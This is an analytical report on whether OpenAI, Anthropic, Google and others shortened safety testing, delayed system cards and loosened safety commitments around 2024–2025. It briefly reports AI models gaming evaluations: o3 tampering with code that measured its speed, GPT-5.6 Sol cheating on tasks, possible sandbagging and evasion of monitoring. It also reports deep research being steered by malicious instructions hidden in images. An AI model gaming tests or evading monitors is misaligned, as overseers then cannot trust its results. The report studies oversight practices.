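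Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports complaints that some testers had less than a week to test o3. It also reports that a person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If so, a week of similar testing would have missed them.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse. The newspaper also found that the company had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. For instance, the safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task, but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models. Four days after the story appeared, OpenAI published the revised framework that dropped the promise.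 The testing seems to have lapsed before that, and before the policy turn, because o1, a 2024 model, had apparently gone without it.

A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model saved during training, and then releasing a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and published what it did. It also said that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

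None of these answers denies that some testers had only days. OpenAI disputed what the short periods meant, much as it had with GPT-4o.

The sources blamed competition, telling the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person who was testing o3, adding that higher demand made the company want it out faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do and that "they're all in a rush", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The United States had no such law under Biden either.

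Some coverage made the drop in testing time look more sudden than it was. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o under its framework in a week in 2024, but Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that the company used to allow months and now gave days. Someone who read only that article would probably assume that months had been normal until 2025.

### What outside testers recorded

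Outside testers sometimes publish how long they had, which is better evidence than an anonymous recollection. METR's evaluation of o3 and the smaller o4-mini "spanned 15 days", according to OpenAI's system card. METR tested earlier checkpoints and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. Both government institutes also had early access, as did Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Pattern Labs, which tests their hacking skills. The card does not list how long any of these four had.

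METR found a serious problem in fifteen days of testing o3. In one task, it asked the model to speed up a computing operation, and in 5 of 24 attempts the model tampered with the code that measured the operation's speed.

The most detailed record concerns GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR published a dated log of its access:

- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint.
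- 5 November: It gained access to the model's visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained and used the model.
- 7 November: It received a second checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI answered the most important questions.
- 11 November: OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
- 12 November: OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
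- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but the log covers ten days. METR had only two of those days to repeat its tests before it sent the preliminary report, and most of the results it eventually published date from after the bug warning. A single figure for "testing time" would leave out these details.

The table puts these figures in order. "Red-teaming" here means work by outsiders before the public launch.

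| Model | Date | What the figure covers | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | All safety work, including safety training | 6 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Red-teaming, on several versions | About 7 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework tests | 1 week | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teaming, on several versions | About 10 weeks | OpenAI |
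| o1-preview | September 2024 | Red-teaming, on several versions | About 6 weeks | OpenAI |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR's access | About 10 days | Unconfirmed |
| o1 | December 2024 | US and British institutes' access | "Limited period" | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o3 | April 2025 | Time for some staff and outside testers | "Just days" | The Decoder |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR's evaluation | 15 days | OpenAI |
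| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR's access, up to its preliminary report | 10 days | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR's access | Not stated | METR |

Every row concerns OpenAI. Comparable figures for Anthropic and Google launches are scarce. More is known about OpenAI's testing, partly because more details have leaked and partly because its system cards sometimes include dates. The series therefore can't show whether OpenAI tested for longer or shorter than its rivals, or whether those rivals shortened their tests at the same time.

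### Why days are a poor measure

Automated tests let a developer do more in a day. For its main results on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked 385 test runs for cheating, some on tasks that would take a skilled person a full day. An automated monitor flagged 27 runs, and staff read those and confirmed cheating in 14, which took far less time than reading all 385 would have.

Earlier work also saves time later. OpenAI turned some of the problems that red-teamers found in GPT-4o into automated tests, which it could then run on other models. This makes its claim about efficiency plausible for known dangers but much less convincing for new ones. If testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, they presumably spent much of that time working out what to look for, which no existing test would have done for them. Experiments with human volunteers or laboratory work are also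 hard to speed up.

Developers now release several models from one base, which makes the average testing time per release look shorter. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI wanted faster tests because companies increasingly update models without fully retraining them. If a company tests a new model for eight weeks and then tests three updates for two weeks each, the average falls to three and a half weeks per release, although the company has done more testing in total and no less on the new model. Similarly, METR had already assessed GPT-5 when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it mainly checked whether the new model was a small enough improvement for its earlier conclusions to hold.

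This could also justify shorter tests for GPT-4o, because it performed about as well as an existing OpenAI model on English text and code. It is a weaker excuse for o3, since METR found that o3's abilities exceeded those of other public models and METR's own projections from past trends.

Tests on checkpoints can make the testing time look longer than it was, because a developer can start them weeks before the model is finished, and the results may not apply to the version it releases. In the technical report on their o1 tests, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that an updated version might produce different findings. OpenAI has said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it.

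Reported testing times also depend on who is testing. A company's own staff can test a model throughout its training, while outsiders usually see it only near the end. Someone who gets five days with a model may be describing a small part of a much longer process. The eight people in the Financial Times story included both insiders and outsiders, so "just days" may mean different things to them.

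More testing days are also of limited use if testers don't have enough information about the model. During the o3 evaluation, METR noticed no sign in the model's outputs that it was deliberately underperforming, but outputs alone might not have revealed this. OpenAI gave METR more information for the GPT-5 evaluation. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), that evaluation included a review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a new checklist, which increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

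By June 2026 METR had even deeper access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version it calls "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time, but the model cheated too often for the result to be reliable. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

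METR concluded that it could not check, in a traditional pre-release evaluation, whether models were learning to evade monitoring. That would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, so extra weeks of the same tests would probably not have helped. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication and to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

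### Did the shortening come before the policy turn?

The figures of six months for GPT-4 and one week for GPT-4o measure different things and come from different kinds of source. Six months is OpenAI's public description of all its safety work on a model it was promoting. One week comes from anonymous insiders and covers only the tests that the Preparedness Framework required. There is no matching figure for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not publish the framework until nine months after that model's release. If the two figures were comparable, the timing test would show that nearly all of the drop in testing time had happened by May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office.

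Outside red-teaming gives a fairer comparison, since it is the same part of the testing process for each model and all the dates come from OpenAI's own system cards rather than anonymous sources. It lasted about thirty weeks for GPT-4, ten for GPT-4o before its launch, and six for o1-preview. That is a fall of about 80%, all before the US election of November 2024. However, the dates show only when outsiders had access, not how many hours they worked, and OpenAI used roughly twice as many people on GPT-4o as on GPT-4.

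METR's testing time shows no clear decline after January 2025, though a drop would be expected if the policy turn had loosened safety practices. METR had about ten days of access in September 2024, 15 in April 2025 and ten in November 2025. This is weak evidence of stability, because there are only three figures and one is unconfirmed.

We can therefore be fairly confident that OpenAI had already cut testing time sharply before the policy turn, though we are much less sure by how much. Some testers may also have lost more time in early 2025. Insiders who spoke to the Financial Times thought that testing had become less thorough. But a test that already takes one week can lose only a few more days, so if the policy turn did make OpenAI less careful, the effect might have appeared in what testers did rather than in how long they had.

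GPT-4o also weakens the policy explanation because the government pressure that disappeared in 2025 had not stopped OpenAI from compressing those tests in 2024. At the time, Biden's executive order was in force, the company had promised the White House that it would test its models, and officials said they expected companies to keep such promises.

OpenAI had promised more time for future tests, but by April 2025 some testers had less than a week. The testers blamed competition with rival companies, though the published accounts don't rule out that OpenAI might have kept its promise if officials in Washington had still been paying attention. Developers also still faced the prospect of regulation, since European rules due later in 2025 would require them to evaluate their most powerful models for risks.

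## Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can usually find out when a developer published a model's system card, but they seldom know how long it tested the model. Between May 2024 and August 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released at least one important model weeks before its card, and OpenAI published no card at all for GPT-4.1. Most of these cases came after the policy turn, but the longest delay was in 2024, and most of the leading models in both years had a card on launch day.

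### How late the cards were

The table covers sixteen releases. Each delay starts on the first day ordinary customers could use the model under its own name, even if they had to pay.

| Model | Developer | Release | System card | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
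| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 0 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 0 |
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
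| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |

The average delay for the four late cards is 43.5 days. For all fifteen releases that had a card, the average is 11.6 days and the median is zero.

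Developers published system cards on time for three of four releases in 2024 and seven of eleven in 2025, a small difference given how few releases there were. Looking only at the late and missing cards would also distort the trend. News coverage of three late cards and a missing one in 2025 might suggest that developers gave up the practice once Trump took office, even though the average delay among late cards fell from 87 days in 2024 to 29 in 2025.

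The political climate alone does not easily explain OpenAI's record. OpenAI published a system card with o3-mini eleven days after Trump's inauguration, then launched deep research without one two days later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, then o3 with one two days later. Political pressure cannot have shifted enough in two days to explain these differences. OpenAI kept publishing cards for its headline models, but published them late or not at all for products it could present as a feature or a minor model. Weaker political pressure may still have affected which products it treated this way.

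The sixteen releases are not a random sample, and they probably make the industry look better than it is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual survey of how much AI companies disclose, gives a broader picture. It covered the flagship models of 13 companies, and only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Late or missing results were therefore common in 2025, but the index does not show whether they had become more common.

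A card published on time may still contain little about safety. Meta published one with Llama 4, but it was about as brief as Google's much-criticised card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025). *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared 100 model cards from across the industry and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card, published in August 2025, well into the policy turn, had the most extensive safety sections of the five leading developers' recent documents.

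### What counts as a release

Deep research is a tool in ChatGPT that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI offered it to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan on 2 February (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that it reached the $20 Plus plan on 25 February, the day its system card appeared. The card was on time if we count from the wider launch. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company used the time before the wider launch for further testing.

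But Pro subscribers were paying customers rather than testers. They were also the first members of the public to use o3, because deep research ran on an early version of the model ten weeks before OpenAI released o3 itself. For 23 days, they could not read what OpenAI knew about the tool's risks. In one small test, for example, malicious instructions hidden in images made deep research put a random location in its answer in 18.5% of attempts without OpenAI's new safeguards and 2.6% with them. An outside tester had also used the tool to find communication channels for a group with a history of promoting violence.

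Google made the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called "experimental", free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the card was missing because the model was experimental. Google published the card on 16 April, when it released a "preview" that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The card was therefore 22 days late if measured from the experimental version, on time if measured from the preview, and two months early if measured from the final version, which Google released in June.

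Calling a model experimental may be a fair warning about its quality, but it doesn't limit what a malicious user can do with it. It is also practical to publish a system card for an experimental model. A month before Google's launch, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and published its system card the same day (OpenAI, 2025).

GPT-4.1 became available even less visibly. Willison reported that for two weeks before its launch, people had been using it under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The ambiguity about GPT-4o favours OpenAI, because outsiders were still testing the model's unreleased voice mode in May and a complete card would have been impossible then. OpenAI could still have published its results for text, which customers were already using.

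### The missing GPT-4.1 card

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Nolan adds that the company pointed to o3 and o4-mini, which outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released both models two days after GPT-4.1.

A less capable model is unlikely to fail tests for dangerous abilities that a more capable one has passed. But a system card also covers how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, which depends on that model's own safety training. GPT-4o also had a card, and GPT-4.1 was clearly better at some tasks. In OpenAI's comparison, human graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

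The day after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework, in which it newly promised to publish test results for major releases. The word "major" let OpenAI keep deciding which models qualified, as it had just done when it judged GPT-4.1 not important enough for a system card. Yet OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026 and continued to offer it to developers after that.

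OpenAI later published documents for much smaller products. By late 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed a card for an image classifier and several addenda for model updates. California's law on frontier models regulated publication by then.

### Which promises the delays may have broken

In their July 2023 pledges to the White House, OpenAI and Google promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, OpenAI, Google and xAI promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders played in assessing them. None of these promises set a deadline, so it is hard to call a late system card a clear breach.

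| Release | Promise in question | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | White House pledge | No deadline, and a card did follow |
| Deep research | White House pledge, Seoul commitments | The card came with the wider launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | White House pledge, Seoul commitments, a voluntary code of conduct of October 2023 | The first version was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | White House pledge, Seoul commitments | Not a frontier model |
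| Grok 4 | Seoul commitments | No deadline, and a card did follow |

GPT-4.1 is the most difficult case. The White House pledges applied only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example. If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably covered. If it means the date of each release, OpenAI's defence that the model was not at the frontier holds, but the same defence would exempt any model slightly weaker than the best one available.

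Critics often appealed to the spirit of the commitments rather than their exact terms. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary written soon after Deep Research launched, called the missing system card "strongly against the spirit" of both the White House and Seoul commitments. It also quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who regretted the lack of even a brief discussion of red-teaming.

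The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro escalated the most. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing card on 2 April, Google said that it had tested the model before release and that more documents were "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the card. When it did, the card was six pages long and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

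On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. They asked the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of its Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, and openly broke its commitment to explain the role of outsiders. The first charge is weak, because the commitment requires a company to assess risks, not to publish a report, and Google says it did test the model. The second is stronger, because Fortune asked Google whether Britain's AI Security Institute was involved and Google did not answer.

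In its reply to the letter, Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5, though it did not say when. Google had taken five months to give this one-line answer, and gave it on the day the letter came out. This is a small piece of evidence that political attention can get a company to disclose something when disclosure is easy. It also shows that such attention continued in 2025, at least in Britain.

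### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than safety. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses, from the sources of its training data to its whistleblower policy. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025 (rounded to 41 in the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)). Judging by these averages alone, transparency rose under Biden and fell sharply under Trump.

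Much of the rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company used its report to publish new information, on an average of 16.6 items.

The lower 2025 scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones either. The researchers replaced or rewrote most of the items for 2025, so 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and their scores averaged only 21.5.

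Nine companies appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55 | 49 | −6 |

The average score for these nine companies fell by about 6 points, so roughly 11 of the 17 points in the headline fall come from changes in which companies the index covered. The 6-point fall reflects a mix of greater secrecy, stricter items in the index, and lower participation. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral. This tends to lower a score because outsiders miss information and companies lose the chance to disclose something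 new.

Some of the decline was real, though. Seven of the nine companies scored lower, including every frontier developer in the group, and only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

### Secrecy about data and computing power

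Companies disclosed very little in 2025 about how they built their models. Their disclosure on this subject is a rough negative control for their safety practices. On average, they scored 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data and 26% for computing power, compared with 32% for risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero for data properties and computing power, but 60% for risks and 80% for the safeguards built into their models.

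The companies' reasons for this secrecy are mostly commercial and would apply under any president. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, though it also mentioned security. Anthropic's entry describes the information for 27 of the 100 items as proprietary. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their data sources, and Anthropic had settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

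Some of the clearest reversals also look like business decisions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Mistral let anyone download the weights of its 2024 flagship model but kept its 2025 flagship closed.

Commercial incentives can explain openness as well. IBM and Writer, which operate under the same U.S. government as OpenAI and Meta, became much more transparent in 2025. Both sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model and so may want to know more about it. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30.

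Some of the lost information was not commercial. In 2024 OpenAI earned a point for the GPT-4 system card's detailed account of how it caught and banned people who misused its models. The o3 card had much less on this. Meta listed the harmful behaviours it trained Llama 2 to avoid, but published no such list for Llama 4. The policy explanation fits these losses better than it fits secrecy about data. They may also have a commercial cause, since Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing a model's risks may make a company easier to sue.

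At least one kind of safety disclosure seems to have improved after the policy turn. Protection of model weights had been the weakest area of the White House pledges, with 11 of 16 signatories scoring zero. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies had published enough about it to earn the point. The two groups of companies differ, and some companies made the disclosure only because the researchers asked. But if companies had published this kind of information mainly out of fear of the federal government, a request from a few academics should not have been enough to get them to do it.

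## What was already loosening in 2024

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week and had its longest delay in publishing a system card. It also closed two teams that worked on the dangers of future AI systems, and Anthropic relaxed much of its safety framework. Companies also tightened some practices that year. Most of the loosening began before the US election on 5 November, so it could not have been a reaction to the result.

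### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems that might one day be more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years, but it closed the team in May 2024.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The Superalignment team did so repeatedly, but executives routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

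The promise was so vague that OpenAI may not technically have broken it before closing the team. One source said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant equal instalments, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Equal instalments would have come to 5% a year, or about 4% by the time the team closed, so a total far below 20% doesn't prove that OpenAI was behind schedule. The refused requests are better evidence that the team was a low priority.

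Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained his resignation on 17 May 2024, four days after the launch of GPT-4o. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. According to Wccftech, he also thought OpenAI was investing too little in security and in making its models resistant to attack, and was neglecting their wider effects on society. None of these complaints was about the government.

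Leike's account fits the competition explanation, but an internal power struggle probably played a part too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power worsened after that, and sources also said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short from the start. If that is right, OpenAI had never kept its promise, so it did not loosen this practice in 2024.

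Commentators disagreed about what the closure meant. According to Lawfare, the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to moving the team's researchers into OpenAI's wider research arm instead of keeping them separate. But he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize testing models under development over theories about future ones. They promised "rigorous testing" days after a launch for which OpenAI had compressed its required tests into a week.

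The evidence doesn't fully support Lawfare's conclusion. The team did research on future systems, so closing it did not directly change how OpenAI tested the models it was about to release. The closure does show that OpenAI could abandon a prominent safety promise with few consequences, even while the White House still cared about safety.

### Other departures from OpenAI

By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. In October, Miles Brundage resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI then closed his AGI Readiness team. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, the team's economists went to work for OpenAI's new chief economist and the other members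 joined various teams.

Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, though he thought OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He said he was leaving mainly for more independence and freedom to publish, and he praised the company's growing investment in safety culture. His departure is therefore weaker evidence of loosening than Leike's.

Rosie Campbell, a former colleague of his who also left in 2024, was more critical. She later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had shifted from a research focus to being "more like a product-focused organization", NeuronFeed reported. She also said that Microsoft once used GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. This presumably happened around GPT-4's launch in early 2023, so OpenAI had safety lapses before 2024 too.

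The departures are hard to interpret as a group. Mira Murati and Bob McGrew left in September 2024, and according to Kahn's sources, both had been involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, so the industry kept their expertise even though OpenAI lost it.

### Freedom to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company. They could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign, broke the agreement, or even acknowledged that it existed. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the equity clause and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing its exit paperwork.

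On 4 June, while Biden was still president, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to prohibit criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them too little protection, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

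The retreat from these agreements was an improvement, but it makes the evidence from 2024 harder to interpret. Former employees had risked losing a great deal of money by speaking out, so some of the increase in complaints that year may have come from people who were newly free to complain rather than from a decline in OpenAI's practices. This affects comparisons of 2024 with 2023 more than comparisons with 2025.

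### What Anthropic changed in October 2024

Anthropic's first revision of its safety framework is the clearest case of a written loosening before the policy turn. Zhu's count shows that Anthropic mostly weakened its commitments, but treats them all as equally important. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the main changes that made the policy less demanding were:

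- **Frequency of tests.** Improvements made after a model's initial training would now lead to a full round of tests every six months instead of every three. A fourfold jump in effective compute would still trigger one as well.
- **Autonomy.** Signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help used to trigger stronger safeguards automatically. They would now lead to more tests and faster preparation of those safeguards.
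- **Safety margin.** Anthropic had promised to leave a buffer of six times the effective compute between its current models and a dangerous level. It replaced this with informal forecasts.
- **Choice of tests.** Anthropic no longer had to specify its tests in advance. It would instead make a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold.
- **Safeguards.** General standards replaced detailed lists of the protections that more dangerous models would need.
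- **Theft of abilities.** Anthropic dropped a promise to protect its existing models against distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Anthropic also made it easier to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival. Its 2023 policy allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI likely to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 escape clause no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor.

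The additions were substantial too. Anthropic created a threshold for models that could automate the work of its junior researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It defined the second case in numbers. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. It also promised to:

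- commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures
- tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the existing standard
- let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously
- make sure that any agreement not to criticise the company left people free to raise safety concerns.

The last two resemble requests in the employees' open letter from four months earlier. The outside review would be limited to procedures and would not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were safe. Anthropic also kept its pause commitment in 2024. If a model needed security the company could not yet provide, Anthropic would stop training models that were at least as capable.

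### The lapses Anthropic admitted

Anthropic published the revision together with a review of how well it had followed the old policy. On its policy updates page, Anthropic listed four lapses:

1. It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
2. It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which the old text could be read as requiring.
3. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
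4. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

The third lapse matters most for safety, because testers who don't get a model's best performance may underestimate what it could do for an attacker. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Anthropic's news post for general readers, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described this lapse more gently, as a missed chance to get "slightly better" performance, and did not mention the buffer.

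In two of the four cases, Anthropic responded by relaxing the rule it had not met, doubling the testing interval in one and dropping the buffer in the other. It argued that the three-month interval had made teams test often rather than well, and that the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. These arguments are reasonable, but a three-day delay was little reason to add three months to the interval. The third lapse was the only one to which Anthropic responded mainly by trying to comply better, and it began tracking such gaps systematically.

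In the announcement, Anthropic attributed the revision to a year's experience and a need for more flexibility, and did not mention competitors or politics, which fits the explanation that a trend was continuing. Anthropic was also fairly open about the changes. Zhu found that the company's own account left out only 12 of the 79 material changes (including additions), though it mentioned another 32 only in general terms.

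### What was getting stronger

Other companies were writing their first safety frameworks in 2024. Of the twelve developers Zhu studied, only Anthropic and OpenAI had one at the end of 2023. Three more, including Google DeepMind and Naver, published theirs in 2024, and the Seoul commitments led others to prepare frameworks for February 2025. Even a vague first framework made a company's promises easier to check.

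The number of outside testers also grew. The US AI Safety Institute, which barely existed at the end of 2023, began testing models, and OpenAI used more outside red-teamers than before, though for shorter periods.

Disclosure also improved. Companies published new information for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, although a change of method inflated the rise in scores. OpenAI, however, published its GPT-4o system card late.

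The gains were mostly in things that a company could publish or sign fairly cheaply, while OpenAI's losses were in time before launch and computing power for safety research, which are both expensive. Commercial competition would tend to produce this pattern, because companies can respond to public concern with documents while still trying to release models quickly. Anthropic's revision fits the pattern less well, since the company loosened a document.

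The gains deserve about as much weight as the losses when judging the industry's written commitments and openness in 2024. The losses matter more when judging the conduct of OpenAI, the leading company, because a new framework at another company, such as Naver's, did not give OpenAI's testers more time.

### Could companies have foreseen the election result?

Companies had some warning of the policy turn. By July 2024 at the latest, they knew that a Trump victory would probably end Biden's executive order on AI, because the Republican platform promised to repeal it. Polls showed a close race. If developers acted in advance, some of the loosening in 2024 could be an early effect of the policy turn rather than evidence that the turn wasn't the cause. The table compares the dates of the main events with the date of the election.

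| Event | Date | Distance from the election | Could anticipation explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI refuses requests for computing power | By late 2023 | About a year before | No |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in a week | May 2024 | Six months before | Very unlikely |
| OpenAI closes the Superalignment team | 17 May 2024 | Almost six months before | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic revises its policy | 15 October 2024 | Three weeks before | Possible, but unlikely |
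| OpenAI closes the AGI Readiness team | 23 October 2024 | 13 days before | Possible, but without direct evidence |
| OpenAI releases o1 after "limited" government testing | 5 December 2024 | One month after | Yes |
| Companies finish drafting the frameworks of February 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Partly after | Yes |

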